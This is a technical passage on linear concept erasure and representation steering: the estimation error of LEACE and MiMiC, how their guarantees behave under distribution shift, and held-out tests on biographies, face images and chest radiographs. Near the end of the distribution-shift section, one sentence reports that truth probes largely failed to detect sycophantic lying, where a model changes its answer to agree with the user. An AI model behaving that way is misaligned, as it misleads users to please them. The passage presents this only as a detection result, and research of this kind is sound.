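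A pseudoinverse makes the formula computable, but it deletes the components of new source inputs in every direction that the source sample missed. The target covariance needs no inverse, so a small target sample causes no numerical error. However, Â has no higher rank than S₁, so the map flattens all source inputs into the few directions that the target sample spans. New target inputs also vary outside those directions, so a quadratic probe can easily tell the two groups apart.

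### An error bound for the map

In the theory of optimal transport, which studies the cheapest ways to move one distribution onto another, MiMiC's formula is known as the linear Monge map. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, bound the error of its sample version under these assumptions:

- Both distributions are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian.
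- All eigenvalues of both covariances lie between two fixed positive constants.
- The source sample has at least d inputs, and the target sample has at least a constant times r₁.

Here r₀ and r₁ are the effective dimensions of source and target (trace over largest variance). Let T be the true map, T̂ the fitted one and n the smaller of the two class samples. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ − 1/n₀,

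E‖T(x) − T̂(x)‖ ≤ C √r₀ · max(√(r₀/n₀), √(r₁/n₁), √(t/n), t/n),

where the average is over new source inputs and C does not depend on the sample sizes or on d.

The error falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data. This is fast for a transport map. Flamary and colleagues cite a lower bound of order n^(−1/d) for maps without the linear structure, which is too slow to be useful at d = 768. Only the exponent of their own rate is independent of d, although they call the rate dimension-free. If every eigenvalue lies between two fixed constants, the effective dimension is at least a fixed fraction of d, and the bound grows like d/√n. A typical input is at a distance of order √d from its class mean, so the error relative to that distance is of order √(d/n).

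The proof splits the error into the target-mean error, the source-mean error multiplied by the size of Â, and the error of Â multiplied by the distance of x from the source mean. The first two terms bound the gap ε₁ − Âε₀. The third averages to zero over source inputs, so it affects the covariance but not the mean.

The bound for Â also contains the condition numbers of both covariances, the ratios of their largest to smallest eigenvalues. A low effective dimension helps a steering vector, but it has both benefits and drawbacks for MiMiC, since directions of tiny variance make the condition number large. The theorem assumes fixed limits on the eigenvalues, so this effect is hidden in its constant C.

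In simulations with Gaussian data in 2, 10 and 100 dimensions, Flamary and colleagues found that the error fell at the predicted n^(−1/2) rate. They then used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with artificially motion-blurred digits as the target class. The fitted map was poor when there were fewer images than pixels, and its error fell at the predicted rate from about 1,000 images onward.

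### Shrinkage, PCA and diagonal maps

Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with (1 − α)S + αI, a weighted average of S and the identity matrix. In the example with n = 2d, α = 0.5 narrows the eigenvalues from 0.09–2.9 to 0.54–1.96 and cuts the largest stretch from 3.4 to about 1.4. Flamary and colleagues used a much smaller α of 10⁻⁶ on the digits, which makes the inverse exist but does little to limit its size. If the source sample has no variance in some direction and the target sample has variance 1, the map still stretches that direction about a thousandfold. This may be why they still saw large errors with fewer than 784 images.

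With shrinkage, the covariances no longer match exactly, even on the fitting data, but the means still do because the fitted map sends μ̂₀ to μ̂₁ for any Â. At α = 1, MiMiC becomes the plain translation and LEACE becomes the orthogonal projection, so α controls how much the map relies on the estimated covariance. An engineer can choose α on held-out data. Shrinking toward the identity makes sense only if the coordinates have variances near 1; otherwise the identity needs rescaling to the average variance.

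Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces d. Singh and colleagues used it to cut the Llama 2 vectors to 768 dimensions in their experiments with web biographies. That lowers the number of covariance entries for the two classes from about 16.8 million to 590,592 and discards the directions of lowest variance, which inverse square roots would stretch most. The guarantee then covers only the directions that remain. This matters little if a new classifier takes the reduced vectors as input, as in their experiments. Steering a running model is harder, because the model needs the full vector. If the engineer adds the discarded components back unedited, any mean gap in them remains. PCA can discard directions that contain such a gap, because it selects directions by variance, without regard to the concept.

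A diagonal map goes further and matches only the variance of each coordinate, multiplying coordinate i by the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's. It needs 1,536 variances at d = 768 and can be computed once each coordinate has two distinct values, but it leaves correlations between coordinates unmatched. How much this matters depends on the coordinate system. For images whose statistics are the same at every position, different spatial frequencies are nearly uncorrelated, so Flamary and colleagues also fitted a map that rescales each frequency separately. On the blurred digits, it reached the predicted rate with little more than 10 images, compared with about 1,000 for the full map. But this test satisfied the map's assumption by design, because a blur rescales each frequency separately. For a language model's representations, no equally suitable coordinate system is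 given in advance.

### What is lost by dropping the covariance

The simplest remedy is to go back to the translation, which uses only the means. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) first derives a steering map that treats each class as a mixture of Gaussians, with a MiMiC-style map for each pair of source and target clusters. It then drops the covariances because large, noisy matrices make the computation demanding and unstable in high dimensions. This leaves a weighted average of the shifts between cluster centres, with weights that depend on the input.

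This version can capture differences in shape between the two classes while estimating only means. But each cluster mean is estimated from a fraction of the data, so with K equal clusters its squared error is K times as large. Because the weights are approximate, mean matching is also no longer exact, even on the fitting data.

The fairness experiments of Singh and colleagues indicate how much covariance matching can help when the sample is adequate. The table compares the two steering maps on the biographies, using the same measure of the difference between men and women as before and the accuracy of predicting the profession.

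| Model | Difference: before | Mean matching | MiMiC | Accuracy: before | Mean matching | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 79.9% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 67.6% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 78.6% | 79.7% | 78.3% |

For BERT and Llama 2, mean matching barely reduced the difference, while MiMiC removed about 40% of it. MiMiC's accuracy was 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points lower than mean matching's. MiMiC also broke up clusters by gender. After the edit, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which matches the share of men in the dataset. Singh and colleagues chose which inputs to edit using a classifier that identified gender correctly 96.8% of the time, so MiMiC achieved these gains without perfect knowledge of the source class. Both maps used the same training data, so the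 table cannot show how quickly MiMiC's advantage would shrink with a smaller sample.

The advantage did not appear in their experiment on dialect. They trained sentiment classifiers on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and varied the share of positive tweets that were in African-American English. Before steering, the classifier's bias grew with that share. Both maps removed the dependence to a similar degree and had similar effects on accuracy, so the additional matrices, each 768 by 768 or larger, gave no benefit in this experiment over the two class means alone.

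## What a change of distribution does to the guarantees

With unlimited fitting data, the class means and covariances in the formulas would be exact, so both kinds of estimation error would vanish. The guarantees would then hold on the distribution P that the fitting data came from, but they could still fail on another distribution, Q. Let δ_P and δ_Q be the concept's mean gaps in P and Q. The conditions below follow from the formulas for the three maps and do not come from a published theorem.

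### When each guarantee survives

An eraser fitted on P multiplies every representation by a matrix A whose kernel is the line through δ_P. It turns the gap of Q, δ_Q, into Aδ_Q, which is zero exactly when δ_Q lies on that line. LEACE therefore still guards the concept in Q if and only if δ_Q is a multiple of δ_P, whether positive, negative or zero.

The mean-matching translation adds δ_P to the source class and leaves a gap of δ_Q − δ_P, which is zero only if δ_P and δ_Q have the same direction and length.

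MiMiC, the mean-and-covariance map of Singh and colleagues, can fail to match the means in Q even if both classes move by the same vector. Let v₀ and v₁ be the vectors by which the source and target means move from P to Q, and let A now be the MiMiC matrix. MiMiC leaves a gap of v₁ − Av₀ between the means, whereas the translation leaves v₁ − v₀. If both classes move by v, the MiMiC gap is (I − A)v and the translation gap is zero. Suppose that on a line the source class has standard deviation 1 in P and the target class 2, so that MiMiC doubles distances from the source mean. If every input in Q lies 3 units further to the right, the edited source mean moves by 6 and the target mean by only 3, a mismatch that the translation would avoid.

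The covariances match in Q only if AΣ₀A = Σ₁, where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are Q's covariances. The only positive definite A that satisfies this equation is the MiMiC matrix computed on Q. Both of MiMiC's guarantees therefore hold in Q only if fitting on Q would produce the same map as fitting on P.

### Kinds of shift

| Change from P to Q | LEACE | Translation | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies only | Means match | Means match | Means and covariances match |
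| Same displacement v of both classes | Means match | Means match | Leaves (I − A)v |
| Covariances only | Means match | Means match | Means match, covariances usually do not |
| Gap k times as long | Means match | Leaves (k − 1)δ_P | Usually leaves a gap |
| Gap in a new direction | Leaves a gap | Leaves a gap | Usually leaves a gap |

A change in class frequencies does not break the guarantee if the make-up of each class stays the same, because the class means then do not change. The old LEACE map may still change the representations more than a refitted one would, since its formula uses the overall mean and the pooled covariance, which depend on the frequencies. If toxic texts become rarer and also come from a different forum, the class means may change too, and the guarantee may no longer hold.

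If only the covariance changes, LEACE likewise loses only its optimality. For MiMiC, the effect depends on how the two class covariances relate. In the example on a line, the edit still works if both standard deviations double. If only the source's doubles, the two classes have equal standard deviations before the edit, and MiMiC makes the source's twice the target's.

A change in the gap's length affects steering but not erasure. A steering vector fitted on severe insults would overshoot on mild ones. If the gap in Q is less than half as long as in P, the translation leaves the averages further apart than they were before.

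A change in direction affects both interventions. The table gives the length of the remaining gap when δ_P and δ_Q both have length 1 but point in different directions.

| Angle between the gaps | Left by an orthogonal eraser | Left by the translation |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 2.00 |

The angle between the mean gaps of two datasets can be large. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared language models' hidden states for factual and hallucinated answers and found that the mean gaps of different datasets were orthogonal. An eraser fitted on one dataset would therefore remove nothing from the gap in another. Within a dataset, removing the gap lowered a linear detector's AUROC from 0.928 to 0.499, which follows algebraically when the gap and the detector come from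 the same data.

For LEACE, the relevant angle is measured in whitened coordinates, where its projection is orthogonal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes for true and false statements transfer between datasets. A cosine between the probes' weight vectors, weighted by the test data's covariance, accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer. The ordinary cosine, which thousands of directions with hardly any variance can distort, accounted for 56%. If the probes are ideal linear discriminants, with weights Σ⁻¹δ, and the datasets share the covariance Σ, the weighted cosine equals the cosine between the two whitened mean gaps. The paper's result concerns probes, but the same quantity determines how much of the gap an eraser leaves. At a whitened cosine of 0.9, LEACE leaves 19% of the squared gap.

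### A changed association with another attribute

The most common reason for a rotated gap is probably that the concept occurs together with another attribute W in P, and does so at a different rate in Q. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) illustrates this with an age direction for image generation. If the prompts used to compute the direction pair a young woman with an old man, it changes gender along with age. Similarly, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues fitted a steering vector on examples mostly about one topic, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with that topic's direction.

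He and colleagues separate the two contributions. Let W be binary, with W = 1 for a share q of the inputs, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares of inputs with Z = 1 among those with W = 1 and W = 0. These two groups have average representations m₁ and m₀, and within them the representation has covariances k₁ and k₀ with Z. Then

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)k₀ + q k₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

The first two terms come from differences between the concept classes among examples with the same value of W. The last term comes from W, and arises only because one concept class has W = 1 more often than the other. The difference ρ₁ − ρ₀ can change between datasets even if the model represents both attributes identically.

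The formula becomes simpler if the effects of the two attributes add up. Suppose that switching Z from 0 to 1 shifts the average representation by c whatever W is, and switching W shifts it by t whatever Z is. Dividing the covariance by π(1 − π), with π the share of inputs that have Z = 1, gives the mean gap

δ = c + βt, where β = Pr[W = 1 | Z = 1] − Pr[W = 1 | Z = 0].

In the chest radiographs of He and colleagues, 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so β is about 0.77. An invented example with the same β has c = (0, 1) and t = (2, 0), so W has twice the concept's effect and acts along a different axis. The gap in P is then (1.54, 1). At another hospital, tubes and collapsed lungs might be unrelated, so that β = 0. The gap in Q would then be (0, 1), which points 57° away from the gap in P.

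An orthogonal eraser fitted on P changes this gap to (−0.46, 0.70), which has length 0.84. It removes only 30% of the concept's own difference and creates a new difference along the axis of W, where the two classes of Q had the same average. Steering adds (1.54, 1) to the source class, which leaves a gap of (−1.54, 0). This removes the concept's own difference completely but moves the source class so far along the axis of W that the class averages end up further apart than before the edit.

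The translation always leaves (β_Q − β_P)t in this model, whatever c is. The table shows the lengths for other associations in Q.

| β in Q | Gap before the edit | After the orthogonal eraser | After the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 1.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.54 |
| −0.5 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 2.54 |

Gaintseva and colleagues proved that LEACE is the same as the orthogonal eraser on standardised data, but using the actual covariance does not solve the problem in the example. If the concept classes are equally common in P and both coordinates have independent noise of variance 1, LEACE leaves 0.85 at β = 0. If the noise variance is 0.1, it leaves 1.10, because its projection is oblique and can lengthen a vector in the original coordinates.

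The length of the gap also doesn't directly measure what an attacker can recover. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, and W = 1 for half the inputs in Q, the best linear score has an AUROC of 0.76 before any edit, 0.70 after the orthogonal eraser and 0.77 after the translation. The gap left after the translation is 54% longer than the original but hardly easier to detect, because W spreads the data along that axis.

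### Gaps that reverse

The association can also change sign. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how language models represent true and false statements about which country a city is in, and the same statements with "not" inserted. For the original statements, truth correlates strongly with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text (r = 0.85). For the negated ones, the correlation is −0.63, since "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the statement false.

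Marks and Tegmark suggest that some models represent a feature such as close association between two terms, which goes with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. In the notation above, the gaps are then c + βt and c − βt, with truth contributing c and close association contributing t. If c and t are perpendicular, three cases are possible:

- The gaps point in nearly opposite directions if the association dominates.
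- They are orthogonal if both contributions are equally long.
- They nearly coincide if truth dominates.

In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false city statements and the direction that separates their true and false negations pass through these arrangements in this order from early to later layers. An eraser fitted on the plain statements would do worst in the middle of this sequence, where it would entirely miss the gap between true and false negated statements. Steering would do worst in the early layers, where it would push false negated statements further from the true ones.

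*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10. This means that the gap between true and false negated statements runs against the probe's weights, but an eraser would need the affirmative and negated gaps to be exactly parallel, which the AUROC does not establish.

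### Fitting on the part that does not depend on the association

With labels for W, an engineer can estimate c instead of δ by comparing the concept classes only among inputs with the same W. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends this for concept activation vectors. If an unwanted feature is correlated with the class label, a vector estimated across classes can mix that feature with the features that define the class, so all the examples should normally come from one class. TC-LEACE applies the same idea to erasure.

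If c and t stay the same, an eraser A that removes c guards the concept within each class of W at any β. Across the whole population, it leaves a gap of βAt, which is zero only if β is zero or A also removes t. Any matrix A that removes the population gap at two different associations β₁ and β₂ also deletes the linear signal of W, because subtracting A(c + β₂t) = 0 from A(c + β₁t) = 0 gives At = 0. He et al. prove a closely related result for a single population. If β is not zero, no release of the data can guard the concept both overall and within W's classes while keeping a linear signal of W.

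This is a serious drawback when W is the task that the representations should support. Holstege and colleagues tested such a change on web biographies, where gender was the concept and being a professor was the task. They varied the association between the two in the fitting data and tested on data where the two were not associated. The advantage of their eraser, SPLICE, over LEACE grew as the association in the fitting data became stronger. But they measured task accuracy, so the experiment does not show how much of the gender gap remained in the test data.

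### Telling shift from estimation error

If an audit finds leakage on Q, the fitting sample may have been too small, or the gap may have changed. More data from P reduces only the first of these errors. In whitened coordinates, a translation fitted on n inputs from P leaves an expected squared gap in Q of

‖δ_Q − δ_P‖² + d/(n p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of positives among the fitting inputs. Suppose that d = 768, the fitting classes are balanced and the shift has length 1.54, as in the example. The total is 5.44 for 1,000 inputs, 2.68 for 10,000 and 2.40 for 100,000, and it never falls below 2.37. Estimation error is the larger part up to about 1,300 inputs, and beyond that most of the error comes from the shift.

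For an eraser, we can write δ_Q = kδ_P + u, where u is perpendicular to δ_P. When the signal is strong, the squared residual is about ‖u‖² + k²e, where e is the earlier estimation error, (d − 1)/(n p(1 − p)). Again, only the k²e term shrinks as n grows.

One can fit the map on increasingly large subsamples of P, apply each version to Q and see whether the remaining gap levels off above zero. Noise in the labelled sample from Q used to measure the gap adds about 0.61 to the squared gap with 5,000 balanced inputs and d = 768, however good the map is. To avoid this bias, one can compute the gap separately on two halves of the sample and take the inner product of the results.

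Refitting is a more direct test. The engineer fits a second map on a sample from Q with the same size and class shares as the original sample from P, then compares the two maps on inputs from Q that neither fit used. If both leave about the same gap, a larger sample is the remedy. If the refitted map leaves a much smaller gap, the shift is responsible. For the translation, the difference between the two expected squared gaps is exactly ‖δ_Q − δ_P‖² if the total variance within the classes is the same in P and Q. The samples must be the same size because a larger sample from Q would also reduce the estimation error, and the engineer would wrongly attribute this gain to the shift. With only 500 labelled inputs from Q, the engineer would cut the sample from P to 500 as well.

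The test can mislead when applied to erasers. If the gap in Q has the same direction as in P but is three times as long, the original eraser leaves k²e = 9e, while a refitted one leaves only e. Refitting therefore helps even though the gap has not rotated, and a larger sample from P would also have helped. Combining the refit with a series of growing subsamples distinguishes this case from a rotated gap.

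In a related check, He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same embeddings that were to be released. This removes both estimation error and distribution shift, so any remaining leakage is what the eraser leaves by design. The check cannot separate the effects of estimation error and shift from each other.

Sampling noise lowers the cosine between the gaps fitted on P and Q even without a shift, so a low cosine alone doesn't establish one. For example, with d = 768 and a true whitened gap of length 1, gaps fitted on two samples from the same distribution, each with 10,000 balanced inputs, have a cosine of only about 0.76. The baseline for comparison is the cosine between gaps fitted on two separate samples from P.

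### Why data from P cannot certify an unknown Q

A test on the fitting data or on held-out data from P has the same outcome whatever Q is, because none of its inputs come from Q. An eraser can therefore pass the test and still fail under Q if the class means of Q differ along a direction that it does not remove. Every affine eraser with a nonzero matrix A leaves such a direction. To construct an example, choose a vector v with Av ≠ 0 and let Q have class means 0 and v. The only affine erasers that guard a concept under every distribution are therefore those that send all inputs to the same point.

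Unlabelled inputs from Q can show that the input distribution has changed, but not whether the gap between the class means has. Suppose the inputs form four equal clusters at the corners of a square. The gap is horizontal if the concept separates the left corners from the right ones, and vertical if it separates the top from the bottom. The unlabelled points are identical in both cases, but an orthogonal eraser for the horizontal gap removes none of the vertical one.

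Any guarantee for Q therefore needs an assumption about how Q relates to P. The strongest assumption is that only the class frequencies change, and then every guarantee carries over. A weaker one is that the gap changes by at most r, meaning ‖δ_Q − δ_P‖ ≤ r. The translation then leaves a gap of length at most r. So does the orthogonal eraser, because it removes δ_P and cannot lengthen the remainder, δ_Q − δ_P.

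Finding a useful r is hard. If new inputs replace at most a share η of each class, and no two representations are more than D apart, each class mean moves by at most ηD and the gap between the means changes by at most 2ηD. The representations of two typical inputs are about 39 apart in 768 whitened dimensions. Even if η is 1% and D is only 39, r = 2ηD is about 0.8.

A model of the shift gives tighter bounds. If only the association with W changes, the translation leaves a gap of |β_Q − β_P| times the length of t, and the engineer can estimate that length from P. In the example, if the engineer knows that β_Q lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the remaining gap is at most 0.54. Otherwise, β_Q could be as low as −1, and the bound is 3.54. The data from P cannot show whether c and t stay the same in Q.

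Another option is to collect labelled data from several domains and assume that δ_Q is a combination of their gaps. An eraser that removes all the gaps then guards the concept in Q, but may remove up to one dimension per domain. Experiments by Ying and colleagues show why this may take many dimensions. Their probes for ordinary kinds of truth largely failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55), but a probe trained on all domains together worked well on every one. Even when a single direction is enough for detection in all domains, an eraser still has to remove the gap between class averages in each of them.

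## Erasure tested on new samples from the same source

When new inputs come from the same source as the fitting data, the class means stay the same, so a linear attacker can recover the erased concept only because the eraser's estimates were inaccurate. Measuring this requires separate sets of labelled inputs for fitting the eraser, training the attacker and scoring the attacker, and some early evaluations did not keep these three sets separate.

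### Early evaluations

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of web biographies. A logistic regression trained to recover it did no better than random. They compared LEACE with two older methods, INLP and RLACE. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out its weight vector, while RLACE trains a projection against an adversarial classifier. RLACE came close to random accuracy with a small edit, but INLP did not. The paper does not state which split of the biographies they used to measure accuracy. If they trained the logistic regression on the same biographies they used to fit the eraser, random accuracy was mathematically guaranteed.

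Belrose and colleagues also tested erasure on a classifier that identifies professions from biographies. Erasure lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158. The gap is measured within each profession, and making the averages for men and women equal over all biographies does not control differences within a profession. In their part-of-speech experiment, they did use separate text for fitting and evaluation, but they measured the language model's loss rather than whether a probe could recover the concept.

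The 2023 forum post *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* tests erasure against a classifier trained on separate data from the same source. The dataset contains pairs of short scenarios, labelled by which one is more pleasant (for example, forgetting a mask on a visit to a pet store or to a nursing home). The post splits about 13,700 training samples in half, uses one half to estimate a direction in the hidden layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, projects that direction out, and trains a linear classifier on the other half. The classifier's accuracy stayed above 50% both for LEACE and for an orthogonal projection along the difference of class averages. Accuracy was about 50% when the classifier was trained on the same half used to estimate the direction.

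A reader asked why the choice of half should matter. The authors replied that the removal can be thought of as overfitting to its own training data, because a classifier can no longer learn the concept from those examples but can still learn it from others. This explanation fits the residual formula. With 4,096 dimensions and about 6,850 balanced fitting samples, e is about 2.4, so a classifier should do clearly better than chance on other examples.

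Some erasers leak because they remove the wrong direction. In the post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, one step of INLP on GPT-2 projected out a gender classifier's weight vector, but the accuracy of a new classifier fell only from 95% to 90%. Shauli Ravfogel, first author on the INLP and RLACE papers, commented there that INLP needs to remove many dimensions even on the training set, which estimation error cannot explain. INLP removes a classifier's weight vector w, whereas linear guardedness requires removing the mean gap δ. Unless the two are parallel, part of the gap remains even with exact means. A probe trained on the fitting data can therefore detect that an eraser targets the wrong direction, but not that it has misestimated the right one.

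### The gender experiment with three splits

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) point out that earlier work on erasure, including *LEACE*, often used the same data to fit the eraser and train the probe. They repeated the gender experiment, fitting the eraser on the training set, training the probe on the development set and scoring it on the test set. They also ran the experiment on versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, and with profession as the concept to erase.

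| Representations | Erased concept | Accuracy before | After LEACE | Always guessing the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gender | 99.1% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
| BERT | Profession | 74.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Gender | 96.1% | 68.5% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Profession | 84.1% | 38.0% | 30.0% |

For the original BERT, LEACE removed most of what a linear probe could use, though the probe still did slightly better than the baseline on gender. An orthogonal projection built from the same class averages also gave 58.6%, as expected, since the two erasers have the same kernel.

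The 68.5% for fine-tuned BERT is harder to explain. For a strong signal, the residual formula depends only on the sample size, the dimension and the class shares, and none of these changed. Naowarat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may encode the concepts more redundantly, but redundancy alone would not help a linear probe, because LEACE with exact means equalises the class averages in every direction. Another possibility is that BERT was fine-tuned on the same biographies used to fit the eraser. It might then represent those biographies somewhat differently from new ones, creating a small distribution shift between the fitting data and the test data.

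### Faces and radiographs, split by person

He et al. ran the most thorough held-out test of LEACE, using embeddings from frozen image encoders. In their scenario, a hospital shares embeddings of its images so that others can train models for one permitted task, W. An attacker knows a sensitive attribute, Z, for some of the patients and wants to infer it for the rest.

The larger of their two datasets is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses. The researchers set aside a fifth of the people for exploratory work and left the other 8,142, with 161,840 images, untouched until the main experiment. Before using those images, they fixed 100 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the permitted task and the other as the sensitive attribute. Of these pairs, 85 had enough images of every combination. The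 embeddings came from four general-purpose encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from images alone.

The other dataset is CANDID-PTX, which contains 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. W is pneumothorax and Z is a chest tube, which shows that the patient has been treated. The three encoders were RAD-DINO, trained on chest radiographs; BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text; and DINOv2. Their documented training data do not include CANDID-PTX.

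In both cases, all images of a person are on the same side of every split, since otherwise a second photograph of someone in the fitting data would count as a new sample. The researchers rotated through five test folds, with the following sizes in each round (computed from the stated proportions).

| Part | Share of images | Faces | Radiographs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting data | 57.6% | 93,200 | 11,100 | Fit the eraser; train and score the in-sample probe |
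| Attacker's data | 14.4% | 23,300 | 2,800 | Train the attackers |
| Test fold | 20% | 32,400 | 3,800 | Score the attackers |
| Validation | 8% | 12,900 | 1,500 | Select among models |

The attackers were a logistic regression and an MLP (a small neural network with two hidden layers). Both were trained on erased embeddings, which doesn't require access to the eraser.

### Three scores for the same erased faces

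After LEACE, a linear probe trained and scored on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair, fold and encoder. The linear attacker, trained and tested on other people, had an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 depending on the encoder, and the MLP averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

The linear result can be set against the theoretical reference. With n = 93,200, d = 768 and an attribute that 20% of the images have,

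e = 767/(93,200 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.051,

which gives a reference AUROC of 0.56. For an attribute as common as its absence the value is 0.55, and at 5%, the rarest that the researchers admitted, it is 0.62. An attacker who has to estimate the residual's direction from 23,300 images would reach only 0.53 at 20% positives, and between 0.52 and 0.55 over the whole range of frequencies.

At 20%, the measured averages lie between the two calculations, or close to the upper end of what the less informed attacker should achieve. The formula likely underestimates leakage somewhat, partly because it treats the images as independent. There are about 20 photographs per person, and 93,200 images of some 4,700 people determine a class average less precisely than images of 93,200 different people would. Estimation error of the predicted size is therefore enough to explain the linear leakage, and there is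 no sign of another cause.

The MLP succeeds mainly because LEACE constrains only the class averages, and estimation error contributes little. In a further comparison, the attackers were also given W and ranked only images with the same value of W. The better attacker in each fold then averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, keeping between 91.5% and 97.3% of its pre-erasure advantage over chance. Someone auditing with a held-out linear probe would therefore find a small leak here but miss a very large one.

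Knowledge of W also helped the linear attacker, which reached 0.579 on average with CLIP embeddings and 0.619 on the one-third of pairs whose attributes were most strongly associated. This excess has another source, which the radiographs show.

### Chest tubes within a diagnosis

Most images with a chest tube also show a pneumothorax, so the diagnosis alone predicts tubes with an AUROC of 0.886. When the attackers were not given the diagnosis, LEACE on RAD-DINO embeddings lowered the better attacker's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.804. An auditor who compares 0.804 with 0.886 might conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the permitted diagnosis.

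He and colleagues show that this is wrong by comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. In that comparison, LEACE reduced the attacker's score from 0.870 to 0.771 and the linear attacker's from 0.822 to 0.606. They also trained attackers on shuffled tube labels to measure noise, and the 97.5th percentile of those scores was 0.578.

Some of that 0.606 may come from estimation error. The eraser was fitted on only about 11,100 images, of which about 820 showed a tube, so e is 1.0, about twenty times its value for the faces. But LEACE doesn't guarantee equal averages within a diagnosis, so part of the leak could remain even with perfect estimates.

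### Fitting the eraser on the released embeddings

To separate the two, the researchers refitted the eraser on the embeddings the hospital would release, including the test fold but not the attacker's training data. The class averages the eraser uses are then exact for the released set, so any remaining linear leak must be one the eraser leaves by design. They added this exploratory analysis after the main experiment. TC-LEACE, their variant, removes the tube gap separately among images with and without pneumothorax. The table gives the logistic attacker's AUROC in each diagnosis group.

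| Encoder | Eraser | Fitted on other patients: no pneumothorax | Fitted on other patients: pneumothorax | Fitted on released images: no pneumothorax | Fitted on released images: pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | LEACE | 0.608 | 0.604 | 0.564 | 0.530 |
| RAD-DINO | TC-LEACE | 0.651 | 0.594 | 0.502 | 0.483 |
| DINOv2 | LEACE | 0.619 | 0.596 | 0.576 | 0.551 |
| DINOv2 | TC-LEACE | 0.666 | 0.585 | 0.539 | 0.507 |
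| BiomedCLIP | LEACE | 0.600 | 0.576 | 0.560 | 0.526 |
| BiomedCLIP | TC-LEACE | 0.635 | 0.575 | 0.497 | 0.496 |

With TC-LEACE the leak almost disappears, so nearly all of it was estimation error. With LEACE it shrinks but remains above chance for all three encoders. Only 170 images in the dataset show a tube without a pneumothorax, so the AUROC in that group has a standard error of about 0.02 from sampling alone, compared with about 0.01 in the other group. After LEACE, the AUROCs for RAD-DINO are roughly three standard errors above 0.5 in both groups, while the 0.539 for DINOv2 after TC-LEACE is less than two standard errors above it.

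The tube information left after LEACE follows from its guarantee of equal means. Pneumothorax is 77 percentage points more common among images with a tube. If a linear score averages d higher when a pneumothorax is present, images with a tube would therefore average 0.77d higher if the tube itself made no difference. LEACE forces the averages with and without a tube to be equal. If the score separates the diagnoses equally well in both groups, images with a tube must then average 0.77d lower than images without one that have the same diagnosis. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can use this offset to detect the tube. The offset arises even with exact means, so more fitting data would not reduce it. More tube information can remain because LEACE removes only one direction, and the tube gap may point in different directions in the two diagnosis groups.

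The offset also appears in the permitted task. Before erasure, a linear pneumothorax detector separated treated cases (those with a tube) from images with neither pneumothorax nor a tube at an AUROC of 0.949, and untreated cases from the same images at 0.886. After LEACE, the AUROC was lower for treated cases (0.614) than for untreated ones (0.808). Over all images, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731 with LEACE, but only to 0.865 with TC-LEACE, which does not force the offset.

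The drawback of TC-LEACE is that it is harder to estimate. The group without pneumothorax had about 100 images with a tube, so e was at least 7.7 there, as calculated earlier. The group with pneumothorax had about 720 images with a tube and 1,120 without, so e was only about 1.7. Consistent with this, the table shows that on new patients TC-LEACE leaks more than LEACE in the group without pneumothorax and slightly less in the group with it. The 0.651 may understate TC-LEACE's leakage, because the attacker had only about 25 images with a tube and no pneumothorax to learn from. On the faces, where every combination of attributes was better represented, attackers who knew W scored 0.004 to 0.009 lower after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

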